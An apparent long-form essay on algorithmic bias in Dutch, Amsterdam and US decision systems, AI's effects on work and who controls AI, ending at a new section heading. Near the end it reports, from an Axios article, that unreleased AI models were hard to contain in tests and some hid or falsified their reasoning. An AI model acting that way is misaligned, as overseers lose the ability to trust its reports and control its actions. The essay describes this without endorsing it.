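In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a program that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the program considered whether applicants had Dutch nationality and gave higher scores to those who didn't. When the program selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The official handling a case couldn't see what had raised the score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. A parent whose childcare contract lacked a signature might have to repay a large sum at once. The authorities also had an incentive to find fraud, because they had to recover enough money to cover the cost of looking for it.

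The Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in 2021. Accounts of it often focus on an algorithm, which Amnesty calls a small though important part of what went wrong. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, blames ministers, judges and parliament itself. Even a perfectly fair algorithm would have sent people into a system where the law treated small mistakes as fraud, budget cuts encouraged officials to look for more fraud, and the administrative courts knew what was happening to families and didn't protect them.

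The number of victims is in doubt. The state has compensated 44,000 people, but sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). These parents qualified because the authorities had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter, but records now suggest that many did get one. The ministry says it can't tell how many without reassessing every file. Neither figure shows how many people the program selected.

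The Dutch case is good evidence that a system can make decisions harder to contest, because neither the parents nor the officials could find out the reasons for a score. It is weaker evidence that the program widened the gap between Dutch citizens and others. Showing that would require comparing the program's selections with those officials made before 2013.

In 2019 Amsterdam started work on Smart Check, a program that would decide which welfare applications should be investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) draws on access to several versions of it. Caseworkers had been choosing the applications, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped for fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors. It expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and to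 save €2.4 million.

The program used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and number of past addresses, but not nationality, sex or age. Its model let people see how each fact affected the score. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how hard it was to decide whether the first version of the algorithm was fair. It flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, about 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, about 14 of them wrongly. Foreign applicants therefore ran a higher risk of a needless investigation. But about 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33 per cent of the foreign applicants, so by that standard Dutch applicants fared worse.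 When one group actually makes more errors, bringing a program closer to one standard tends to move it further from the other. The city chose to equalise the risk of a needless investigation because it knew how much distress an investigation causes.

The city's analysts then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to past cases where applicants of non-Western nationality had made errors, and more to cases where they had made none. They did the reverse for applicants of Western nationality. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the program became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents. It also seemed more accurate than the caseworkers on past applications.

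In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. It was now more likely to flag Dutch people wrongly than foreigners, and 22 per cent more likely to flag women wrongly than men. Investigations rose because the program predicted far too many errors. More than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city could have corrected this by raising the score that triggered an investigation.

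The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the program wrongly flagged 200 people, a 22 per cent difference would mean 110 women and 90 men. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Officials working on the project wanted another year of tests, but the alderman responsible ended the project in November 2023 because he didn't think he could defend a biased algorithm. The city had spent roughly €535,000 by then.

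Amsterdam ended Smart Check and went back to its caseworkers. Like the program in the pilot, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. As far as anyone can tell, both using Smart Check and ending it preserved this gap. The city had followed most of the reformers' advice and still didn't get a program worth using, though reformers can point out that it found the problem quickly and let outsiders check its work. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. A pilot can find it early, but by then it has already harmed real applicants.

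### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals used the algorithm that ranked patients by the cost of their care to fill places in programmes that give extra attention to people with complex medical needs. There aren't enough places for everyone. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with a score in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, while doctors helped decide for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles.

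In a hypothetical case, two patients have the same five chronic illnesses. One has good insurance and sees several specialists, and his care costs $10,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work and distrusts doctors, so her care costs $7,000. A program trained to predict costs will correctly predict that his care will cost more, and will give him a place in a care scheme ahead of her. Her need is as great as his, but the program ranks her as healthier because she has had less care in the past.

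Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that, at the 97th percentile of a program's risk scores, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The fault was in the choice to predict costs. The program predicted these equally well for both groups, so an engineer who checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

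To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those getting extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also tried predicting other things, and a program that didn't rely on future cost alone reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. They measured bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

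This program carried an old inequality in access to medicine into a new decision. It was compared with a feasible alternative, so its makers deserve some blame. The comparison doesn't show whether doctors would have chosen better without a score. It also counts against a purely technical reading of "bias", since changing the program's aim mattered more than improving its model.

Researchers have since worked on finding such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity that could identify cost as a poor target from the records of 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which facts the hospital algorithm should use. When a program predicts a poor substitute for what people care about, giving it more information can make its choices worse, because some facts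 help it predict only the substitute. For example, how far a patient lives from a hospital may help predict her bills much more than her health.

Under President Biden, the federal government wrote a rule that explicitly forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care, but *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* explains that lawsuits and a change of administration have left the rule's future uncertain. Outsiders also can't easily tell who has stopped using cost as a proxy for medical need. The 2019 study didn't name the algorithm, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers declined to comment on it.

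### Hiring and policing

The most important American lawsuit about AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reports Derek Mobley's claim that software from Workday, a company that sells personnel systems, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. In May 2025 a federal judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join his claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the claims. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

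Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's defence against the plaintiffs. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the features in question, that two different companies built those features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age claim. It wants the court to make the plaintiffs sue individually. The hearing is due in March 2027.

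Workday's argument may be correct, but it also shows why such decisions are hard to contest. An employer can say that it relied on the software, and the software's maker can say that the employer decided. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's products. If a hundred of them screened applicants in the same way, a person who did badly on one screen would do badly on all of them, whereas a hundred prejudiced managers would differ in whom they rejected. But because the software is shared, 15,000 people might be able to sue together. The case also tests Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that algorithms make discrimination easier to expose.

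Legislators have started to address the gap in responsibility between employers and AI vendors. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to AI. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. When the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025, his staff found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. Even if the law was adequate, applicants gained little from it while the city enforced it so weakly.

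*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, provides evidence that AI can also improve hiring. In their experiment, a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters judged every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants who spoke to the AI got 12 per cent more job offers and were 17 per cent more likely to be in the job a month later. Of those given a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. The firm replaced one part of a process that worked badly and kept people responsible for the result. These findings don't contradict Workday's critics, who object to software that ranks applicants before anyone reads their applications.

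The best field experiment on policing is older. In Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013, police commanders sent patrols on randomly chosen days to places an algorithm had picked, and on the other days to places human analysts had picked. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported in 2018 that the racial make-up of the people arrested was about the same on both kinds of day. Two of the three had helped found the company that sold the algorithm, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss.

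This seems to contradict the Oakland simulation, in which extra patrols produced more records, which led to still more patrols. The results probably differ because the Oakland study used drug crimes, which are mostly recorded when an officer sees them, while the Los Angeles algorithm predicted burglaries and car thefts, which victims report wherever the police are. The experiment also compared the algorithm with analysts who used much the same records. Its results suggest that the software did not widen a racial gap in arrests, but they don't show whether both methods preserved one.

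Such software can also be inaccurate. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the same company's program had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Predictions that officers ignored probably did residents little harm, but residents still paid for the software.

### Novices, experts and owners

Most people in these cases had no choice about the system. Economists have measured how AI affects a different group, the workers and business owners who use it as a tool.

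Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The agents' employer introduced a program that suggested replies during customer chats. The rollout happened in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the program with those still waiting for it. On average, the program let agents resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled agents improved by about 30 per cent, while the best got only slightly faster and their work became slightly worse. The economists think the program had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to the others.

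A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly selected some of 640 entrepreneurs to receive an assistant based on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The published version of the study reports no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

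A support agent asks a narrow question, and the program can offer an answer that has worked for a colleague at the same company. A shopkeeper who asks how to earn more might get five sensible ideas, such as cutting prices or advertising, and has to know which one suits her shop. AI seems to help novices most when they don't have to judge its suggestions themselves, or when a bad suggestion is easy to recognise. Newer models are better than GPT-4 and can prompt a shopkeeper for more detail about her business, so the losses in Kenya might not recur. Still, giving everyone the same AI won't by itself close a gap that depends on judgement, and in this trial it widened an existing gap.

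The gap between workers can narrow without workers as a group becoming better off. Suppose a novice handles 10 calls a day and an expert 20, and a customer pays the firm $10 a call. The firm takes in $300 a day and pays the novice $80 and the expert $120. With AI, the novice handles 14 calls and the expert 21, and the firm takes in $350. Since the novice can now do most of what the expert does, the firm raises the novice's pay to $90 and cuts the expert's to $100. The difference in pay falls from $40 to $10, and the share of revenue going to wages falls from 67 to 54 per cent.

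Supporters of wider access would point to the novice's gains, and anti-capitalist critics to the owner's. The study of support agents doesn't settle the disagreement, because it measured output rather than how the firm divided the proceeds. If call volume did not rise, the firm might also decide it needed fewer people, and the novice's job would be an obvious one to cut.

### Fewer first jobs

Companies in the United States may already be cutting white-collar jobs by not filling them. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. According to the report, the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million if they had kept growing at their 2005 to 2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000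 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

The figure of 1.5 million is a poor measure of AI's effect because it is the gap from a trend line, which would include everything else that slowed hiring. The researchers mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause, since white-collar employment started to fall only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it.

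The report's figures on job advertisements are more useful. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. This comparison rules out causes that affected all industries equally, but industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, may also have hired too many beginners in 2021. The Center for Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that entry-level technology hiring in New York has fallen sharply, which either AI or earlier overhiring could explain.

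A November 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford addresses part of this problem by comparing workers within the same firms. Using payroll records, the researchers found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. High borrowing costs can't easily explain the difference, because they should affect a firm's young accountants and young porters alike. CareerForce, Minnesota's state employment service, cites the study but notes that others have reached different conclusions.

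More employers report increasing entry-level hiring than reducing it. Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* is a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in the spring of 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent reported more entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent reported less, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). But executives have a reason to give reassuring answers, and the survey counts employers, not jobs. If nine small firms each hire one extra graduate and one large bank hires 500 fewer, most employers have increased their hiring even though total hiring has fallen by 491.

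On this evidence, AI has probably reduced some junior hiring in the most exposed occupations, but it probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If so, it has widened the gap between people who already have careers and people trying to start one. That gap could do lasting damage, because novices who aren't hired can't benefit from software that would make them better at the job.

### Richer and poorer countries

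Microsoft estimated in January 2026, mainly from data on the use of its own products, that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the global South. Both rates had risen since the first half of the year, from 22.9 and 13.1 per cent respectively. The difference between them grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but the Northern rate remained about 1.75 times the Southern one, so whether the gap widened depends on the measure.

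Adoption figures don't show who benefits, and the trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs is a reason not to assume that people who use AI gain from it. Another Kenyan trial had a better result. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a program that read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the program made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment, according to doctors who reviewed the records. Their patients were not significantly more likely to say they had recovered, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. But clinicians with little specialist help nearby have more to gain from a second opinion than those in a hospital full of specialists, so the trial supports the case for wider access better than adoption figures do.

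### What separates the cases

| Case | Who set the goal | What the people affected could do | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch childcare benefit** | Tax authorities that had to recover their costs | Appeal without knowing the reasons | No clear comparison | Harder to contest |
| **Smart Check** | City officials | Advise, but not stop it | Caseworkers | Gap preserved |
| **Hospital algorithm** | Its maker and the health systems that used it | Little, since a patient who isn't selected receives no refusal | A program with a different target | Gap preserved |
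| **Workday** | Employers and the software's makers | Sue, slowly | Not yet known | Possibly harder to contest |
| **Support agents** | Their employer | Ignore a suggestion | Agents without the program | Gap in output narrowed |
| **Kenyan entrepreneurs** | The entrepreneurs | Ignore the advice | Entrepreneurs without the assistant | Gap in results widened |

People who choose their own goals don't always gain, since the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya asked their own questions and still lost money. But when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about other people, the goal explains a great deal about who gains and loses. The tax authorities wanted to recover money, and the hospital algorithm predicted spending. Both goals were easy to express in money but only loosely connected to what the people affected needed. The hospital case is encouraging because changing the algorithm's target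 removed most of the bias while leaving the same institutions in charge.

A right to appeal protects people less than it seems to if they don't know the reasons for a decision or if the law is harsh. Dutch parents could go to court, but for years the courts failed them. Benefit recipients seem to understand this. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of it.

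Before the program existed, Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop some of the variables, including age, and in March 2022 asked it to stop the project altogether. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Officials later ended the project for reasons similar to those the recipients had given. Relational and decolonial critics can fairly say that the city would have saved money by listening, though the recipients' objection would have applied just as much to a program that worked.

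Critics usually give too little weight to whether AI replaced something worse. The Philippine AI interviews improved on human ones, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased before Smart Check and presumably still are. The city promised a report on their bias but has postponed it several times. Anyone who judges AI only against perfect fairness will sometimes end up defending an unfair human process because nobody has measured how unfair it is.

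Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city and opposed Smart Check, suggested that the city could instead build a program to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied for it. Such a program could use much of the same data and methods. But it would increase the city's welfare spending if it worked, whereas officials had expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year.

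## Evidence on who controls AI

Amsterdam could end Smart Check because the city controlled it. A city that rents a language model can stop using it, but can't change its training data or prevent the owner from withdrawing it. People who discuss control of AI often don't distinguish between using a system, owning it and having the right to decide about it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years. Hardly any of these people own shares in an AI company, and those who do have little say in what it builds. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has sold shares on the stock market, so a retired teacher may own a little of it through her pension fund, but she won't be consulted on which models it releases.

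OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell who has the right to decide. A non-profit foundation controls the company, under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The foundation is supposed to ensure that AI benefits everyone, while the company's investors expect a return. *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required the foundation to add one director of its own within a year, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The overlap between the boards is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show how the directors vote when the mission and the investors' interests diverge.

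### A measure of concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Suppose four firms sell credit scores and have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. Ten equal firms would give 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. If the second and third firms merged, the index would rise to 4,200. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition authorities treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

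Concentration in AI chip design is far above that level. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia alone therefore adds more than 3,600 to the concentration index, whatever its rivals' shares. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and Huawei has a small but growing share. These estimates count all chips sold since 2022, or since 2024 for some of Nvidia's rivals, so they would be slow to show a rival catching up.

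Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't make them. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If its share were 95 per cent, the index would be above 9,000.

In cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in large data centres, the ranking of firms is clearer than their market shares. *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) ranks Amazon first, Microsoft second and Google third. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39 per cent more than a year earlier. A ranking isn't enough to calculate the index, because three firms with 30, 20 and 15 per cent of a market would add 1,525 to it, while three with 50, 30 and 15 per cent would add 3,625.

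The largest technology companies are also reserving future supplies of AI hardware and memory. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google accounts for $811 billion of these commitments, about two fifths of the total.

Even an exact index of market concentration would measure only competition between sellers. If ten firms of equal size sold credit scores and all gave lower scores to people without a fixed address, the index would be low, but a homeless applicant would be no better off than with a single seller that did the same.

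### Who makes the models

Companies take part in much of published AI research, and they build nearly all the leading systems. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (92 per cent), universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or being cited often. A list of all AI models would include many more small ones from universities.

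The United States made about 1.7 times as many notable models as China by either of two published counts. The full chapter lists 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The counts may differ because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list.

OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. These counts are a poor measure of market share because they give a minor release the same weight as a company's best model, and customers don't spend equally on the two. Treating the counts as market shares would put the index below 1,000, which would suggest healthy competition.

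Revenue gives a different impression. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd reports that leading forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is recent revenue extended to a full year, so $5 billion in a month is $60 billion annualised. According to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, the combined figure was $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August.

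Anthropic's annualised revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. These figures show that two companies are collecting a great deal of money and that a leader can quickly lose its place. They aren't market shares, because Google and many others also sell AI.

### Where the computing power is

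The United States has received an estimated 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Counting data centres is a less useful comparison because it doesn't account for their size. It places Germany, with 529, ahead of China, with 449.

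Keeping up in AI development is expensive. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stanford HAI puts the growth of the total stock at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an organisation with 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power that bought no more chips would have 3 per cent a year later. This is a large part of why universities made so few notable models.

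### What companies disclose

Outsiders have more trouble contesting decisions about a model if they don't know how its maker built it. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information, such as where their training data came from and how much energy they used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have.

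Much of the fall in scores may come from changes in the test. The researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score, 14. Some companies also didn't submit a report in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

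Comparing companies that took both tests is more informative. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. The new indicators applied to all of them, so a harder test is unlikely to fully explain Meta's fall. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had released before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

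Companies could disclose much more if they wanted to. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history. Companies that, like IBM, sell mainly to businesses scored well above those that sell to the public. A bank that buys a model for its loan department can demand to know what is in it, but a rejected loan applicant who asks a chatbot for help has no such bargaining power.

### Close rivals and published weights

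Concentrated markets can still be competitive, and the best AI companies are closely matched. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Four substantial companies sell access to closed models, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. Customers therefore have the competition that supporters of wider access rely on.

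Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) are public, offer another way out. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, measures how far they lag behind closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

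Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles new problems. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

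Whether it matters that a model is a few months old depends on the use. A refused applicant can write a good appeal with an older model, but a company that has to find a flaw in its software before criminals do needs the best model it can get.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, which widens access by giving the rest of the world an alternative to a few American companies. Chinese companies built these models with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. But people who can choose between an American and a Chinese model still have no say in what either company builds next. Interconnects also describes the adoption of open models as heavily concentrated, so people use fewer of them than are available.

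### What published weights leave out

Open weights are only part of what someone would need to control a model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which would also include the training data and code. People who have only the weights can't check what the model learned from or rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 in the transparency index.

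The association also needs chips to run the model. If a model has a trillion parameters, about the size of Ergo, and each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Holding them takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars and notes that demand exceeds supply. At $30,000 each, 13 chips would cost $390,000. The association would almost certainly rent them from a cloud company, which may be Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

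The association is still much freer than it would be with a closed model, because several cloud companies can run the same weights and it can move if one of them raises its price. Smaller models avoid the problem altogether. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

The association also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and on governments letting them. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Governments can also control the supply of chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, though Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers have moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia. He also cites research that found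 China more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions.

### Models that outsiders can't use

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, for use in securing their software. The company said it did this because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It ended the restriction on models of this strength in June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. But the practice continues elsewhere, and according to PYMNTS, OpenAI limited its own cybersecurity model to vetted users in November.

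There is a good safety case for such limits. A company can correct a model it runs itself, or cut off a user who abuses it, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked from patches, or software fixes, that had not yet reached users. Such a model endangers anyone who is slow to update their software. If defenders get the strongest models first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

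Companies also hold models that almost nobody outside can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. In tests, the models have been hard to contain, and some have hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it. Employees are debating whether to keep future models inside the companies for good, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

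Readers can't check what the sources said about these tests, and worried employees are probably more likely to speak to a journalist. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are powerful. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

Critics can accept the danger and still object that private companies are deciding who benefits. Suppose the bank has access to a restricted model and the town's small credit union doesn't. The bank finds and repairs the flaws in its systems in a week. The credit union uses different software and has to wait, although its members' savings are just as exposed. If both used the flawed software, the repair would protect the credit union too, but only after it installed the patch, and the Firefox test shows how dangerous that delay can be.

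As Lazar argued about contact-tracing apps, a company may choose wisely and still lack the right to choose for everyone. This objection is stronger if executives put profit ahead of safety, as the sources worry they will, because the same executives decide which models are too dangerous to release. They also decide how the company may use a model that nobody else has. If that model helps the company's researchers build the next one, the company's lead will grow out of public view.

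An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The safety case therefore supports limiting access to dangerous models, but it doesn't settle who should set the limits. A public body could decide which hospitals, utilities and small lenders get early access without publishing any weights. It might be slower than a company, and a government might want the best hacking tool for its own spies, so critics who propose this would have to explain who would oversee that body.

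### Old powers and new ones

The claim that AI strengthens *existing* power structures is partly about who was already powerful. The table uses ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to separate before from after.

| Layer | Who leads | How concentrated | Powerful before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Making chips** | TSMC | Close to a monopoly | Yes |
| **Designing chips** | Nvidia | Very, with an index above 3,600 | Yes, but much less so |
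| **Cloud computing** | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | A few very large firms | Yes |
| **Closed models** | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | A few firms, which overtake each other | Only Google |
| **Open-weight models** | Moonshot, other Chinese companies and Amazon | Many makers, but a few popular models | Some of them |
| **Use** | More than a billion people | Widely spread | Mostly not |

The old powers are strongest in the layers that everyone else depends on. Anthropic, a new power, had only $1 billion in annualised revenue at the start of 2025. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At an annualised revenue of $65 billion, or about $16 billion a quarter, that would be roughly 60 per cent of its revenue.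 Much of that money goes to companies that were already rich. Amazon and Google also invested in Anthropic, as Microsoft did in OpenAI, so they gain from the newcomers' success as owners too.

Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, observes that the AI companies are becoming "hyperscalers", or firms that run enormous data centres. If they come to own the computers they now rent, Amazon, Microsoft and Google will lose some of their power over them. Nvidia and TSMC will keep theirs unless others learn to design and make chips as well as they do.

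A change in which companies lead AI doesn't necessarily change the structure of control. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI, one American company that sells access to closed models replaced another as the leader, and the users of both had as little say as before. The firms in charge have changed since 2022, especially among the makers of models, but private companies in a few rich countries still largely make the decisions. China is the main exception, because its companies publish models that compete with American ones and its government has its own plans for them.

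## What happened when collective approaches were tried

Several groups have tried to give people outside AI companies a say over the technology. Some asked the public for advice, while others let participants make decisions or own what they built. Advice can matter too, so judging any of these efforts requires checking whether the system changed as a result, whether anyone was better off, and whether the arrangement lasted.

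### A constitution from a thousand Americans

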